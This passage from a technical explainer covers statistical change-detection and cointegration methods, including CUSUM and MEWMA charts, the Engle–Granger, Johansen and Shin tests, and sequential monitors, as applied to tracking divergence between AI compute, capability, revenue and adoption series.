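With quarterly readings, T² would take about 15 years to detect a shift at a distance of 1, and the MEWMA would take about 3 years. Adding series that don't change slows detection. The MEWMA needs 10.2 readings to detect the same shift with two series and 20 readings with twenty series.

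Correlation between two series makes a shift in only one of them easier to detect. If ECI growth drops by one standard deviation while compute growth stays the same, and the correlation is 0.9, the shift has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.3. A two-series MEWMA would detect it in about four quarters, while a CUSUM on the ECI alone would need nearly nine at the same false-alarm rate. As with T², this advantage depends on a good estimate of the correlation.

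The MEWMA has a weakness called inertia. If chance has pushed the average to one side when a shift begins on the other, the average must first move back, which delays the signal. With two series and r = 0.1, readings that settle at a distance of 1 push the average past the limit in 11 quarters if it starts at zero, but in 16 if it starts at the limit on the opposite side. Lowry and colleagues therefore recommend always running a Hotelling chart alongside the MEWMA.

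Like T², these charts react to shifts in any direction. *Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance* (2022) contrasts them with charts designed to detect shifts in particular directions.

### Choosing the threshold

Bourazas gives an approximation by Siegmund that shows how the run length of a CUSUM that watches one direction depends on k and h:

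ARL ≈ (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), where b = h + 1.166.

For the run length after a shift of δ standard deviations, replace k with k − δ. With k = 0.5, quarterly data and a shift of one standard deviation, the tradeoff is:

| Mean time between false alarms | h | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 years | 2.2 | 1.2 years |
| 25 years | 2.8 | 1.5 years |
| 50 years | 3.5 | 1.8 years |
| 125 years | 4.4 | 2.3 years |
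| 250 years | 5.1 | 2.6 years |

Making false alarms twenty times rarer only about doubles the delay. Each halving of the false-alarm rate adds roughly 1.4 quarters.

SAS, a statistical software company, lists three ways to choose k and h, based on run lengths, error probabilities or cost. For the cost method, suppose a false alarm is as bad as R quarters of delay, and real breaks come every M quarters on average. The average loss per quarter is then roughly R divided by the false-alarm run length, plus the mean delay divided by M. This loss is lowest when the false-alarm run length is about R × M/2.

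If breaks come every five years (M = 20) and a false alarm is as bad as ten quarters of delay, the best run length is 100 quarters, which gives h = 2.8. The common factory setting of h = 5 would make sense only if a false alarm were as bad as more than 90 quarters of delay. An analyst who responds to an alarm by rechecking the data and the forecast should choose a much lower threshold.

All these figures hold only if the analyst knows the true mean and standard deviation. A CUSUM is especially sensitive to an error in the mean, because it adds the error again every quarter. With 12 calibration quarters, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.29 standard deviations. By Siegmund's formula, that error cuts the false-alarm run length of the two-sided chart with h = 5 from about 465 quarters to about 110. If the mean is correct but the standard deviation is underestimated by 10%, the run length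 falls from 465 quarters to about 195.

Gandy and Kvaløy proposed widening the limits until the false-alarm run length reaches its target in 90% of calibration samples. In the textbook chapter's example of an EWMA chart (the single-series version of the MEWMA) with 100 calibration readings, their method raises the limit from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations of the weighted average.

Dependence between readings makes false alarms much more frequent. Bourazas applies a CUSUM designed for one false alarm in 200 readings to a series in which half of each deviation carries over to the next reading. False alarms then come every 38 readings. The standard remedy is to model the dependence and chart the model's prediction errors. A rise in scatter can also set off the chart. If the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, the same CUSUM signals after about 15 readings.

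### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is real depends on both the chart and how common breaks are. Suppose a CUSUM gives one false alarm in 100 quarters, or about an 8% chance in any two years, and detects 80% of real breaks within two years. An alarm is then ten times as likely with a break as without one, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of a break by ten.

If the analyst's starting probability of a break was 20%, the odds go from 1:4 to 10:4, and the probability rises to 71%. A starting probability of 5% rises to 34%, and one of 1% rises to only 9%. A second alarm from an independent chart would raise the 34% to 84%. But two AI indicators seldom provide independent evidence, because one unusual model can move several benchmarks and the revenue figures together.

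False alarms also become more frequent as charts are added. For p independent three-sigma charts, *Multivariate Control Charts* gives the chance of at least one false alarm at each reading as 1 − (1 − 0.0027)ᵖ. With quarterly readings, four charts produce a false alarm about every 23 years, twelve about every 8 years, and a hundred about once a year. An analyst who looks through a hundred series and reports the most unusual one is in effect running a hundred charts.

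Widening the limits restores the overall false-alarm rate but slows detection. Twelve three-sigma charts would need their limits widened to about 3.7 standard deviations, which raises the mean delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 44 quarters to about 280. For twelve CUSUMs, the same correction adds only about five quarters. When the series are closely correlated, however, widening the limits on separate charts makes a change in their relationship even easier to miss, so a single MEWMA is the better choice.

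### When the shift is not the expected size

The main objection to the CUSUM is that the analyst must choose k before knowing how large the change will be. Moustakides proved in 1986 that a CUSUM with k = δ/2 detects a shift of δ faster than any other chart with the same false-alarm run length, but the proof covers only shifts of that size. Bourazas points out that a three-sigma limit is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, which makes it ideal for a shift of six standard deviations.

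How much does a wrong guess cost? Siegmund's formula gives approximate delays for one-sided charts that all produce one false alarm in 200 readings:

| Chart | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM designed for 0.5 | 19 | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| CUSUM designed for 1 | 22 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| CUSUM designed for 2 | 34 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Single readings only | 53 | 17 | 3.5 |

The CUSUM designed for a shift of one standard deviation is within about 15% of the best in every column. The objection is stronger for very small shifts, and for sudden jumps of three standard deviations or more, where a limit on single readings detects the change faster.

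For that reason, practitioners often run a CUSUM and a single-reading chart together. With the standard settings, the pair would give a false alarm about every 206 readings if the two never signalled together. Widening the single-reading limit to 3.5 standard deviations brings that interval back above 370 readings, and the limit still catches a jump of four standard deviations in 1.4 readings on average. An EWMA chart with a weight of 0.4 offers a compromise in a single chart. According to the textbook chapter, it takes an average of 12.7 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation and 1.95 to detect a shift of three, with a false alarm every 370 readings.

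A divergence may also grow gradually. If a mean drifts by 0.1 standard deviations a quarter without noise, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 signals in quarter 15, while a three-sigma chart signals in quarter 31. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) provides software that calculates run lengths under drift with noise included. Charting growth rates avoids part of the problem because a steadily widening gap in levels is a constant gap in growth.

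Adaptive charts change their settings as data arrive. An adaptive CUSUM estimates the current shift from recent readings and sets k to half the estimate, and an adaptive EWMA gives more weight to a reading that is far from the average. These charts cover a wider range of shifts, but their limits usually have to be set by simulation, and an estimate based on a few noisy quarters may give the wrong k. With only a dozen or so quarterly readings, a fixed CUSUM paired with a single-reading limit is easier to calibrate and check.

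## What if the series trend, and how does cointegration help?

T², CUSUM and MEWMA charts all compare readings with a fixed mean. The level of training compute has no fixed mean, so the examples so far have used quarterly growth.

Suppose an analyst charts the level anyway, calibrating a three-sigma chart on 12 quarters in which log compute grows by exactly 0.175 a quarter. The standard deviation is 0.63, all of it due to the trend. If growth continues unchanged, the chart signals in the sixth quarter of monitoring and in every quarter after that. The chart never signals if growth stops when calibration ends, because the reading stays 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Adding a second series doesn't help, because any two series that rise steadily have a correlation close to 1 in the calibration data, whether or not they are connected.

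### When readings depend on earlier readings

Charting growth removes the trend, but one quarter's growth may still resemble the last (autocorrelation). This made false alarms about five times as frequent in Bourazas's CUSUM example. Vanhatalo and Kulahci (2015), in *The Effect of Autocorrelation on the Hotelling T-2 Control Chart*, simulated the effect of autocorrelation on T², using 500 calibration readings and a limit meant to give one false alarm in 370 readings. They compared ignoring the autocorrelation, finding a new limit by simulation, and charting the residuals (prediction errors) of a model that forecasts each reading from the previous ones.

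The table shows average run lengths for two series in which 20% of each deviation carries over to the same series and 50% to the other. The shocks to the two series have a correlation of 0.9.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Autocorrelation ignored | Adjusted limit | Model residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 423 | 370 | 391 |
| 0.5 in one series | 24 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.5 in both | 260 | 218 | 355 |
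| 1 in both | 97 | 86 | 240 |

The residual chart is the slowest of the three when both series move together but the fastest when one moves alone, which is the case that matters for divergence. It lost this advantage with five series and mild positive autocorrelation, where it was the slowest.

Ignoring the autocorrelation gave slightly fewer false alarms than intended here, because extreme readings came in clusters with longer waits between them. That result depends on how the analyst estimates the covariance matrix. Some textbooks recommend estimating it from the differences between successive readings, because a sudden shift in the calibration data then barely affects the estimate. But successive readings in an autocorrelated series are similar, so their differences understate the normal variation. With this estimate, false alarms came every 21 readings in the same two-series example.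 With five series, they came every 46 readings when a quarter of each deviation carried over to the next reading, every 10 when half did, and at almost every reading when 95% did.

Residual charts have their own weakness. If 95% of each deviation in a single series carries over to the next reading, and the series' mean jumps by one standard deviation, the first residual after the jump is 3.2 times the usual size. After that, the model uses the previous reading to predict most of the new level, and the average residual falls to 0.16 times the usual size. The chart therefore detects the jump either immediately or after a long time. Vanhatalo and Kulahci also assumed that the analyst knows the forecasting model exactly, so they call their results for residuals a best case.

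As the carry-over approaches 100%, the series stops returning to its mean and becomes integrated. Then neither a new limit nor a forecasting model can restore a fixed mean for the chart.

### Spurious regression

Regression, the usual method for measuring how one series depends on another, can also give misleading results when the series are integrated. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated pairs of independent random walks (running totals of random steps), each 50 readings long, and regressed one on the other. An ordinary test at the 5% level should find relationships in about 5 of 100 such pairs, but it found them in 76. When they regressed a random walk on five unrelated ones, the test found a relationship in 96 of 100 trials, and the regressions explained 59% of the variation on average.

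The ordinary significance test treats every reading as new information, but a random walk's latest value is mostly its previous value. Fifty readings may contain only two or three real swings, and two series with so few swings often move together by chance. Granger and Newbold estimated that a coefficient should be about 11 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2, to count as significant.

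A high R², the share of variation that a regression explains, does not show that trending series are related. One economist regressed British consumption on money stock and autonomous expenditure (spending that does not depend on income) for 1947 to 1962 and got an R² of 0.99. With yearly changes in place of levels, the corrected R² was −0.03. A low Durbin–Watson statistic is a better warning sign. The statistic is near 2 when successive residuals are unrelated and near 0 when each closely resembles the last. It averaged 0.32 in the single-pair simulations.

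McCallum objects in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?* that a careful researcher would notice such residuals and re-estimate the equation with a correction for autocorrelation. In his simulations, false findings then fell close to their intended rate. The correction fixes the significance test, but it is less useful for measuring a long-run gap. Engle and Granger (1987) point out in *Co-Integration and Error Correction* that when two series are linked in the long run, the same correction gives unreliable estimates of the slope that links them, however much data there is.

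### Three ways to remove a trend

The right correction depends on the kind of trend. A series that returns to a fixed line has a deterministic trend, and one that wanders has a stochastic trend. Log compute could have either or both.

Subtracting a fitted line removes a deterministic trend, but it also discards the growth rate and any evidence that two series grow at linked rates. If the trend is stochastic, the series still wanders after the subtraction. With the quarterly scatter of 0.04 assumed in the earlier illustration, log compute would typically be 0.16 from its old line after four years, a factor of 1.45, even with no change in how it grows.

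Differencing replaces each reading with its change since the previous one, which removes a stochastic trend. Granger and Newbold found false relationships in only 2% to 10% of trials after differencing their random walks. They recommended differencing for highly autocorrelated series, though not as a universal solution, and suggested building models with both levels and changes.

Differencing discards the gap between the levels. Suppose the ECI gains 0.3 points a quarter less than its old relationship with compute implies, while its quarterly growth scatters by one point. After five years the index is 6 points behind, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. That gap would be visible in the levels, but no single quarter's growth would look odd. A CUSUM on growth with k = 0.5 would be little help, because it subtracts more each quarter than the shortfall adds.

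Cointegration analysis uses the levels of the series. The movement they share cancels out, which leaves a residual with a fixed mean that an analyst can chart. If compute and capability stalled together, this residual could stay at zero throughout, so the analyst would need a separate chart to track the group as a whole.

### The Engle–Granger test on a small example

Engle and Granger's method has two steps. The invented data below cover 14 quarters of log training compute and a capability index. By construction, the long-run relationship is index = 120 + 20 × log compute, and half of any gap between the index and that value closes each quarter before a new random shock is added.

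| Quarter | Log compute | Index | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 120.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 125.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 126.5 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 130.5 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 133.0 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 136.2 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 141.6 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 145.5 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 149.3 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 150.4 | −0.9 |
| 11 | 1.74 | 155.0 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 1.95 | 159.9 | 1.1 |
| 13 | 2.09 | 161.3 | −0.2 |
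| 14 | 2.28 | 164.8 | −0.5 |

The first step is an ordinary regression of the index on log compute, which gives

index = 120.3 + 19.7 × log compute.

The last column of the table is the cointegration residual. The estimated slope is close to the true value of 20 despite the small sample. Regression estimates the long-run slope well when two series are cointegrated, because any slope other than the true one gives residuals that wander without limit, and least squares minimizes the sum of squared residuals.

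The second step tests whether the residual is stationary. The analyst regresses each quarter's change in the residual on the residual's previous value. The coefficient should be near zero if the residual wanders, because its previous value doesn't help predict the next change, and negative if gaps tend to close. Here it is −0.67 with a standard error of 0.275, so the test statistic is −0.67/0.275, or −2.44. Economists call this a unit-root test because a wandering series has a carry-over coefficient of exactly one. When the changes depend on earlier changes, the analyst adds those to the regression too. This version is called the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, and Engle and Granger recommend it for most applications.

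An ordinary t-table would call −2.44 significant. It is the wrong table for two reasons. The statistic does not follow the usual distribution when the residual wanders, and least squares has already chosen the slope that makes the residual look as stationary as possible. MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, ran very large simulations to find the correct limits and summarised them in formulas. For two series at the 5% level, without a time trend in the regression, the limit is

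−3.336 − 6.110/T − 6.823/T²,

where T is the number of changes in the residual. Fourteen quarters give T = 13:

| T | Two series | Two series, trend included | Four series, trend included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | −3.85 | −4.58 | −5.64 |
| 25 | −3.59 | −4.18 | −5.04 |
| 50 | −3.46 | −3.98 | −4.73 |
| 100 | −3.40 | −3.88 | −4.58 |
| Very long | −3.34 | −3.78 | −4.43 |

The simulations started at T = 20, so the first row is an extrapolation from the formulas. The first column of limits assumes that the series have no steady drift. For series that drift, as AI indicators do, MacKinnon suggests adding a time trend to the first regression and using the stricter limits. In the example, that changes the statistic only to −2.48, against a limit of −4.58, so the test still fails to detect a relationship that exists by construction.

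If the analyst knew the slope in advance, they could skip the first regression and apply an ordinary unit-root test to the gap. This would be easier to pass, with a limit of −2.86 for long series without drift. Economic theory sometimes supplies a slope, such as when it implies that two prices should move one for one, but no theory predicts how many ECI points a tenfold increase in compute should add.

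### The error-correction equation

If two series are cointegrated, at least one of them must respond to the gap between them. Otherwise the gap would never close. Granger proved that the converse holds as well, so a cointegrated system can always be written as a set of error-correction equations. In the example, one of them is

change in index = 19.7 × change in log compute − 0.67 × last quarter's residual + shock.

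Suppose the index ends a quarter 2 points above the line and compute then grows by 0.175. The expected gain in the index is 3.5 − 1.3, or about 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 with no gap. The estimated speed of correction, 0.67, is well above the true value of 0.5, which shows how imprecise an estimate from 14 quarters can be.

A second equation, for compute, would show whether compute also responds. Engle and Granger estimated both equations for American consumption and income from 1947 to 1981. When the two were out of line, consumption closed about 14% of the gap each quarter, while income's response was too weak to distinguish from zero. For AI, the same pair of equations could show whether compute spending follows revenue or revenue follows compute, which T² cannot show.

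*Distributions of error correction tests for cointegration* (Ericsson and MacKinnon, 2002) gives critical values for testing cointegration from the coefficient on the gap in an error correction equation, without a separate test on the residual.

### Johansen's test for several series

Two series can have only one cointegrating relationship. Four can have up to three, and the Engle–Granger regression estimates only one of them. It can also give different answers depending on which series the analyst puts on the left-hand side. Søren Johansen's method treats all the series alike and estimates how many relationships there are. Johansen, in *Cointegration. Overview and Development*, writes the system as

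Δxₜ = αβ′xₜ₋₁ + terms in earlier changes + εₜ.

Here xₜ is the list of series in quarter t, Δxₜ is its change and εₜ is the shock. Each column of β defines one stationary combination of the levels, and α contains the speeds at which each series responds to each combination's deviation from equilibrium. The number of independent stationary combinations, r, is the cointegrating rank. A system of p series has p − r common stochastic trends, which are the separate random-walk components that drive the series.

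If compute, capability, cost and adoption all followed a single wandering force, such as investment, the cointegration rank would be three. A rank of one would mean three separate forces and one stable relationship, and a rank of zero would mean no stable relationship.

To estimate the rank, the method finds the combinations of past levels that best predict the next changes. It gives each combination a score λ between 0 and 1, which is high if the combination predicts the changes well. The trace statistic for "at most r relationships" adds up the scores that remain after the r largest:

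trace = −T × [ln(1 − λᵣ₊₁) + … + ln(1 − λₚ)].

Suppose 100 quarters of data on four series give scores of 0.40, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. For r = 0 the statistic is 83.8. The 5% limit is 53.4 if the series have no linear trend, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis of zero relationships. For r = 1 the statistic is 32.7, just below the limit of 34.8, so the analyst stops and estimates one relationship and three common trends. Series with a linear trend need other limits, and Johansen's *Determination of Cointegration Rank in the Presence of a Linear Trend* (1991) works out that case. A related test uses only the largest remaining score. EViews' software guide *Johansen Cointegration Test* says that the two tests can disagree, and that the analyst should then prefer the result whose relationships make sense.

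In small samples the trace test tends to find too many relationships. Johansen (2002), in *A Small Sample Correction for the Test of Cointegrating Rank*, simulated five unrelated series with 50 readings each and a model with two lags. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% found at least one relationship in 37% of trials. His correction reduced this to 11%. When 60% of each deviation in growth carried over to the next period, the error rate was 83% without the correction and about 4% with it. Growth in AI indicators may well persist in this way, because developers expand their data centres over several quarters. An uncorrected trace test on a short AI record could therefore find relationships that do not exist.

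### Why a failed test does not show divergence

The null hypothesis of the Engle–Granger test, which the analyst keeps unless the data contradict it, is that the series are not cointegrated. A result like −2.48 means only that the data do not rule out a wandering gap. In the invented example, the gap wasn't wandering. In one of Engle and Granger's simulations, the augmented test detected the relationship only 31% of the time, even with 100 readings and a fifth of the gap closing each period.

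An analyst who wants evidence of divergence needs a test whose null hypothesis is that the relationship holds. Yongcheol Shin published one in 1994 that keeps a running total of the regression residuals, added in order. If the residuals are stationary, positive and negative values keep cancelling and the total stays small. If they are nonstationary, long runs with the same sign push the total far from zero, and the analyst rejects cointegration when it is large enough. *Extended Critical Values for a Simple Test for Cointegration* (Sephton, 1994) provides critical values for a similar test by Leybourne and McCabe.

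It makes sense to run both kinds of test. If the Engle–Granger test rejects and Shin's does not, the evidence favours a stable relationship. The reverse result is evidence against one. If neither test rejects, the record is too short or too noisy to tell, which is the most likely outcome with a dozen quarters of data.

A relationship can also change once and then hold in its new form. Barassi, Caporale and Hall (2001), in *Testing for Changes in the Long-Run Causal Structure of Cointegrated Vector Autoregressions*, review work showing that a single break makes the usual test miss cointegration too often. AI data could easily contain such a break, since ECI growth rose from 6 points a year to 14 when reasoning models arrived. If training compute grew 5× a year throughout, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to about 9 points before the change and 20 after it, so a single regression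 over both periods would fit neither.

Gregory and Hansen's 1996 test allows the relationship between the series to change once, at an unknown date. The analyst repeats the Engle–Granger regression for each possible break date, letting the intercept or the slope change at that date, and keeps the most negative test statistic. The critical values are stricter than in the ordinary Engle–Granger test because the analyst picks the most extreme of many statistics.

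| Test | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Engle–Granger | No cointegration | A stable relationship |
| Johansen | At most r relationships | More than r relationships |
| Shin | Cointegration | No stable relationship |
| Gregory–Hansen | No cointegration | A relationship, possibly with one break |

A rejection in the last row does not prove a break, because the test can also reject when the relationship stayed constant.

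None of these tests is designed to detect a change in which series adjusts to the other. Barassi and colleagues argue that such changes are common in economics. When countries form a monetary union, exchange rates can no longer respond to differences in prices, so prices have to respond to each other, but the long-run relationship between them still holds. The AI equivalent would be a shift from revenue following compute to compute following revenue. The gap between them might stay as small as before, but it would imply different forecasts.

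### Do AI series suit the framework?

The biggest difficulty is that AI indicators have grown so steadily. If two series each grow at a steady rate, their logs can be rescaled to keep a constant gap, even if the series are unrelated. Suppose the logs of training compute and the number of rooftop solar panels both scatter around fixed trend lines. The rescaled gap is then stationary, and a cointegration test may well indicate a relationship, although all the series share is that they rise over time. Engle and Granger defined cointegration for series with no deterministic component. They noted that the idea could extend to series with trends if the trends were proportional, but did not pursue that case.

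The 14-quarter example shows how much a common trend can exaggerate the evidence for a relationship. Log compute explains 99.7% of the variation in the index, but the quarter number alone explains 99.5%. Adding a time trend to the regression changes the slope on log compute from 19.7, with a nominal standard error of 0.3, to 17.2, with a standard error of 7.5. Almost all the apparent precision came from both series rising. Only the irregular part of their growth can show that they are linked, and a short, smooth record contains very little of it. An analyst should therefore include the trend, even though the relationship will usually look much weaker.

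Cointegration also requires something that closes the gap between the series, and for compute and capability it is hard to say what that would be. A better training method raises capability at every level of compute, and developers retain it. If such improvements arrive irregularly and are permanent, the gap between capability and compute is itself an integrated series, so the two are not cointegrated. Engle and Granger similarly found no cointegration between American wages and prices in thirty years of monthly data. They suggested that adding a third series, such as productivity, might restore it. The counterpart for AI would be a measure of algorithmic efficiency, but if the analyst infers efficiency from capability and compute, the relationship among the three series holds by definition.

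The scale of an index matters too. Shifting the ECI or multiplying it by a constant changes only the estimated intercept and slope, but stretching one end of the scale turns a straight-line relationship into a curve and makes the residual drift.

Adoption bends for another reason, because a share of users cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the odds that a firm uses AI double every year, starting from 1 to 9. The share rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64%, 78% and 88%. Its base-10 logarithm gains 0.26 in the first year and only 0.05 in the sixth. This would look like divergence from a steadily growing compute series, even though adoption followed the same rule throughout. The log of the odds gains 0.30 every year, which avoids the problem if the ceiling is 100%. If only 70% of firms will ever have a use for AI, the log of the odds bends too. Johansen lists nonlinear cointegration among the field's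 open problems, along with short samples.

Revenue and spending on compute are more promising candidates for cointegration than compute and capability. A developer whose spending on compute grows faster than its revenue must eventually raise revenue or slow spending, which is a reason to expect the gap to close. But investors can postpone that adjustment for years, and the residual would then look nonstationary in any record now available.

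## How can a long-run relationship be monitored as new data arrive?

A cointegration test evaluates a finished record. Zeileis, Leisch and colleagues (2005), in *Monitoring structural change in dynamic econometric models*, call this classical approach retrospective because it uses a historical data set of a given length. Someone who follows AI indicators gets new readings every quarter, and the obvious step is to add them to the record and run the test again.

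### Why repeating a test causes false alarms

An ordinary 5% test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time an analyst runs it. Suppose the gap between two indicators varies around zero, independently from quarter to quarter, with a known standard deviation. Every quarter the analyst tests whether the average gap since monitoring began differs from zero. The chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after 5 quarters, 19% after 10 and 25% after 20. Independent tests would give 64% after 20 quarters, but the chance is lower here because successive tests share most of their data. It still rises toward 100% as monitoring continues.

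The CUSUM and MEWMA charts have the same property, which is why their users speak of the average time between false alarms. In 1996, Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed a monitor that instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The analyst estimates a relationship on a calibration period, adds up the later residuals, and signals when the total crosses a boundary that rises over time. Trapani and Whitehouse (2020), in *Sequential monitoring for cointegrating regressions*, give a standard form of the boundary:

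boundary = c × √m × (1 + k/m).

Here m is the number of calibration readings and k is the number monitored so far. The boundary has to rise because chance deviations accumulate and any error in the calibrated mean is added to the total every quarter. For residuals with a standard deviation of 1, setting c to 2.24 keeps the chance of ever crossing the boundary at about 5%. With 25 calibration quarters, the boundary is 11.6 after the first monitored quarter, 15.7 after ten and 22.4 after 25.

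Many other boundaries would give the same error rate. Chu and colleagues conceded that the choice among them is "often dictated by mathematical convenience rather than optimality."

### Wagner and Wied's procedure

Wagner and Wied (2014), in *Monitoring stationarity and cointegration*, adapted this approach to cointegration. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a calibration period and an end date for monitoring. Let T be the number of readings in the two periods together.
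2. Estimate the trend and slope from the calibration period only. Also estimate ω², the long-run variance of the residuals, which allows for dependence between successive residuals.
3. Each quarter, calculate the new residual using those fixed estimates.
4. Keep a running total S of the residuals, starting from the first calibration quarter.
5. Add up S² over the monitored quarters so far, subtract the sum of S² over the calibration quarters, and divide by ω²T².
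6. Divide the result by s⁵, where s is the fraction of T that has elapsed, or by s³ if the relationship has no time trend. Signal the first time the answer exceeds the limit in absolute value.

The running totals of the residuals, S, come from Shin's test. Doubling the length of the record multiplies the sum of S² by roughly 4 if the residuals are stationary and by roughly 16 if they have a unit root.

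The 14-quarter example of compute and capability can serve as a calibration period. Its residuals add up to zero, as they always do in a regression with an intercept, and the sum of S² is 9.8. Suppose the index then falls behind its old relationship with compute by one more point each quarter:

| Quarter | Residual | S | Sum of S² since monitoring began | Ratio to calibration sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
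| 15 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 16 | −2 | −3 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 17 | −3 | −6 | 46 | 4.7 |
| 18 | −4 | −10 | 146 | 14.9 |

If the residuals had instead repeated their first four calibration values, the sum after quarter 18 would have been only 3.3.

The estimates stay fixed because a regression refitted every quarter would gradually absorb the change. Fixed estimates also make the monitor sensitive to a new slope. If the index starts to rise less with each increase in compute, the residual contains a multiple of compute, so it wanders too. The analyst therefore can't tell from an alarm whether the relationship has disappeared or has only changed its slope or trend.

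Wagner and Wied found their limits by simulating a million series. The limits depend on the calibration period's share of T, the combined length of calibration and monitoring, so the analyst must decide in advance when monitoring will end. For example, 24 calibration quarters make up two thirds of T if monitoring lasts 12 quarters, but only one fourth if it lasts 72.

Economists have since applied the procedure to American house prices and, in *Monitoring Euro Area Real Exchange Rates*, to exchange rates. Software for it is available from CRAN, the public package library for the statistical language R.

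### Why ordinary least squares is not enough

With enough data, ordinary least squares gives the right slope for cointegrated series, but in finite samples the estimate can be biased. Suppose an investment boom raises training compute and, in the same quarter, funds better training methods, so capability rises by more than the extra compute alone would raise it. The shock to compute is then correlated with the residual, which economists call endogeneity. Endogeneity and autocorrelation together bias the estimated slope by an amount that differs between data sets, so no single table of alarm limits would be valid.

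Wagner and Wied consider three estimators that remove this problem in large samples:

- Fully modified least squares estimates how the shocks are related over the long run and subtracts their effect. The analyst has to decide how many past quarters to include in that estimate, and how to weight them.
- Dynamic least squares adds past and future changes in compute to the regression. The analyst has to choose how many.
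- Integrated modified least squares regresses the running total of the index on the running total of compute, and adds the level of compute as an extra variable. Estimating the slope then requires no such choices, although the monitor still needs an estimate of ω².

In their simulations, the integrated version usually produced the fewest excess false alarms and the dynamic version the most. In many designs, though, the integrated version was slightly less likely to detect real breaks.

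### Trapani and Whitehouse's monitor

Trapani and Whitehouse use ordinary least squares, because their method depends only on how fast the residuals grow. They add up the squared residuals since monitoring began and divide by the long-run variance to get Q. They then compare Q with a reference curve:

g = [(m + k) + ((m + k)/m)²]^(1 + γ).

The constant γ is 0.45 in the simulations, and a smaller value makes the monitor more sensitive. Q grows more slowly than g while the relationship holds, and faster than g after the slope changes or cointegration disappears. With 25 calibration quarters and 25 monitored quarters, g is about 325. Q should be about 25 if nothing has changed, so the squared residuals would have to average roughly 13 times their normal size for Q to reach g.

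The ratio of Q to g has no convenient distribution, so the analyst converts it into a score that does. They first calculate exp(g/Q) − 1, which is very large while the relationship holds and much smaller after a break. They then multiply its square root by each of R random draws from a standard normal distribution, and count how many products fall below 1 and how many below −1. If the relationship holds, the products are so spread out that about half fall below each value. After a large break, they cluster near zero, so nearly all fall below 1 and almost none below −1.

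The departures from one half give a score Θ, which averages about 1 while the relationship holds and approaches R after a break. Each quarter, the monitor adds (Θ − 1)/√2 to a running total and signals when the total crosses a boundary. Because the scores depend on random draws, two analysts with the same data can get different results.

Trapani and Whitehouse multiply the earlier boundary by (k/(m + k))^η, with η between 0 and 0.5. Setting η to 0 gives the original boundary. A higher η lowers the boundary in the first quarters, and c has to rise to compensate, to about 2.8 when η is 0.45. For 25 calibration quarters, the two boundaries are:

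| Quarters monitored | η = 0 | η = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| 25 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| 50 | 33.6 | 35.0 |

A plain running total of standardised residuals shows the effect on delay most simply. If their mean shifts by one standard deviation as soon as monitoring starts, and there is no noise, the total crosses the first boundary in quarter 21 and the second in quarter 14. If the shift comes after ten quarters of monitoring, the total takes another 29 quarters to cross either boundary. A high η therefore helps mainly with early breaks. *Sequential monitoring for explosive volatility regimes* (2024) uses the same parameter in a monitor for financial volatility, and adds other statistics designed to detect early changes.

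In Trapani and Whitehouse's own monitor, η matters less. When R is 25, one quarter with the maximum score adds 17 to the total, enough to cross either boundary during the first ten quarters. Most of the delay is the time Q takes to reach g. In a simulation with 100 calibration readings and a moderate change in slope, raising η from 0 to 0.45 cut the average delay from 31 readings to 26. Trapani and Whitehouse recommend 0.45 because it shortened delays and kept false alarms below 5% in most designs.

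### Performance with short calibration periods

The shortest calibration period Trapani and Whitehouse tried was 25 readings, a little over six years of quarterly data. They monitored another 75 readings, with any break coming after reading 50, and compared their method with the integrated version of Wagner and Wied's. All the monitors had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Results for η = 0.49 were almost the same as for 0.45.

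| Result | Wagner–Wied | Trapani–Whitehouse, η = 0 | Trapani–Whitehouse, η = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, independent residuals | 6% | 14% | 15% |
| False alarms, 50% carry-over | 12% | 10% | 11% |
| False alarms, 90% carry-over | 28% | 23% | 24% |
| Slope rises from 1 to 1.5: detected | 55% | 86% | 84% |
| Average delay (readings) | 26 | 12 | 11 |
| Cointegration lost: detected | 56% | 95% | 93% |
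| Average delay (readings) | 32 | 19 | 18 |

The detection and delay figures are for independent residuals. They somewhat overstate the performance of Trapani and Whitehouse's monitor, because its false-alarm rate was more than double the intended rate and a chance signal after the break counts as a detection. A signal before the break counts as a negative delay, which lowers the average delay. Even so, the monitor took about three years of quarterly readings to detect a changed slope and more than four to detect lost cointegration.

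Doubling the calibration period to 50 readings, with 50 left to monitor, lowered the false alarm rate to 4.5% for η = 0.49. With 90% carry-over, the rate was about 7%, compared with 27% for Wagner and Wied's method. But the longer calibration left only 25 readings after the break, and the monitor detected lost cointegration in 58% of trials.

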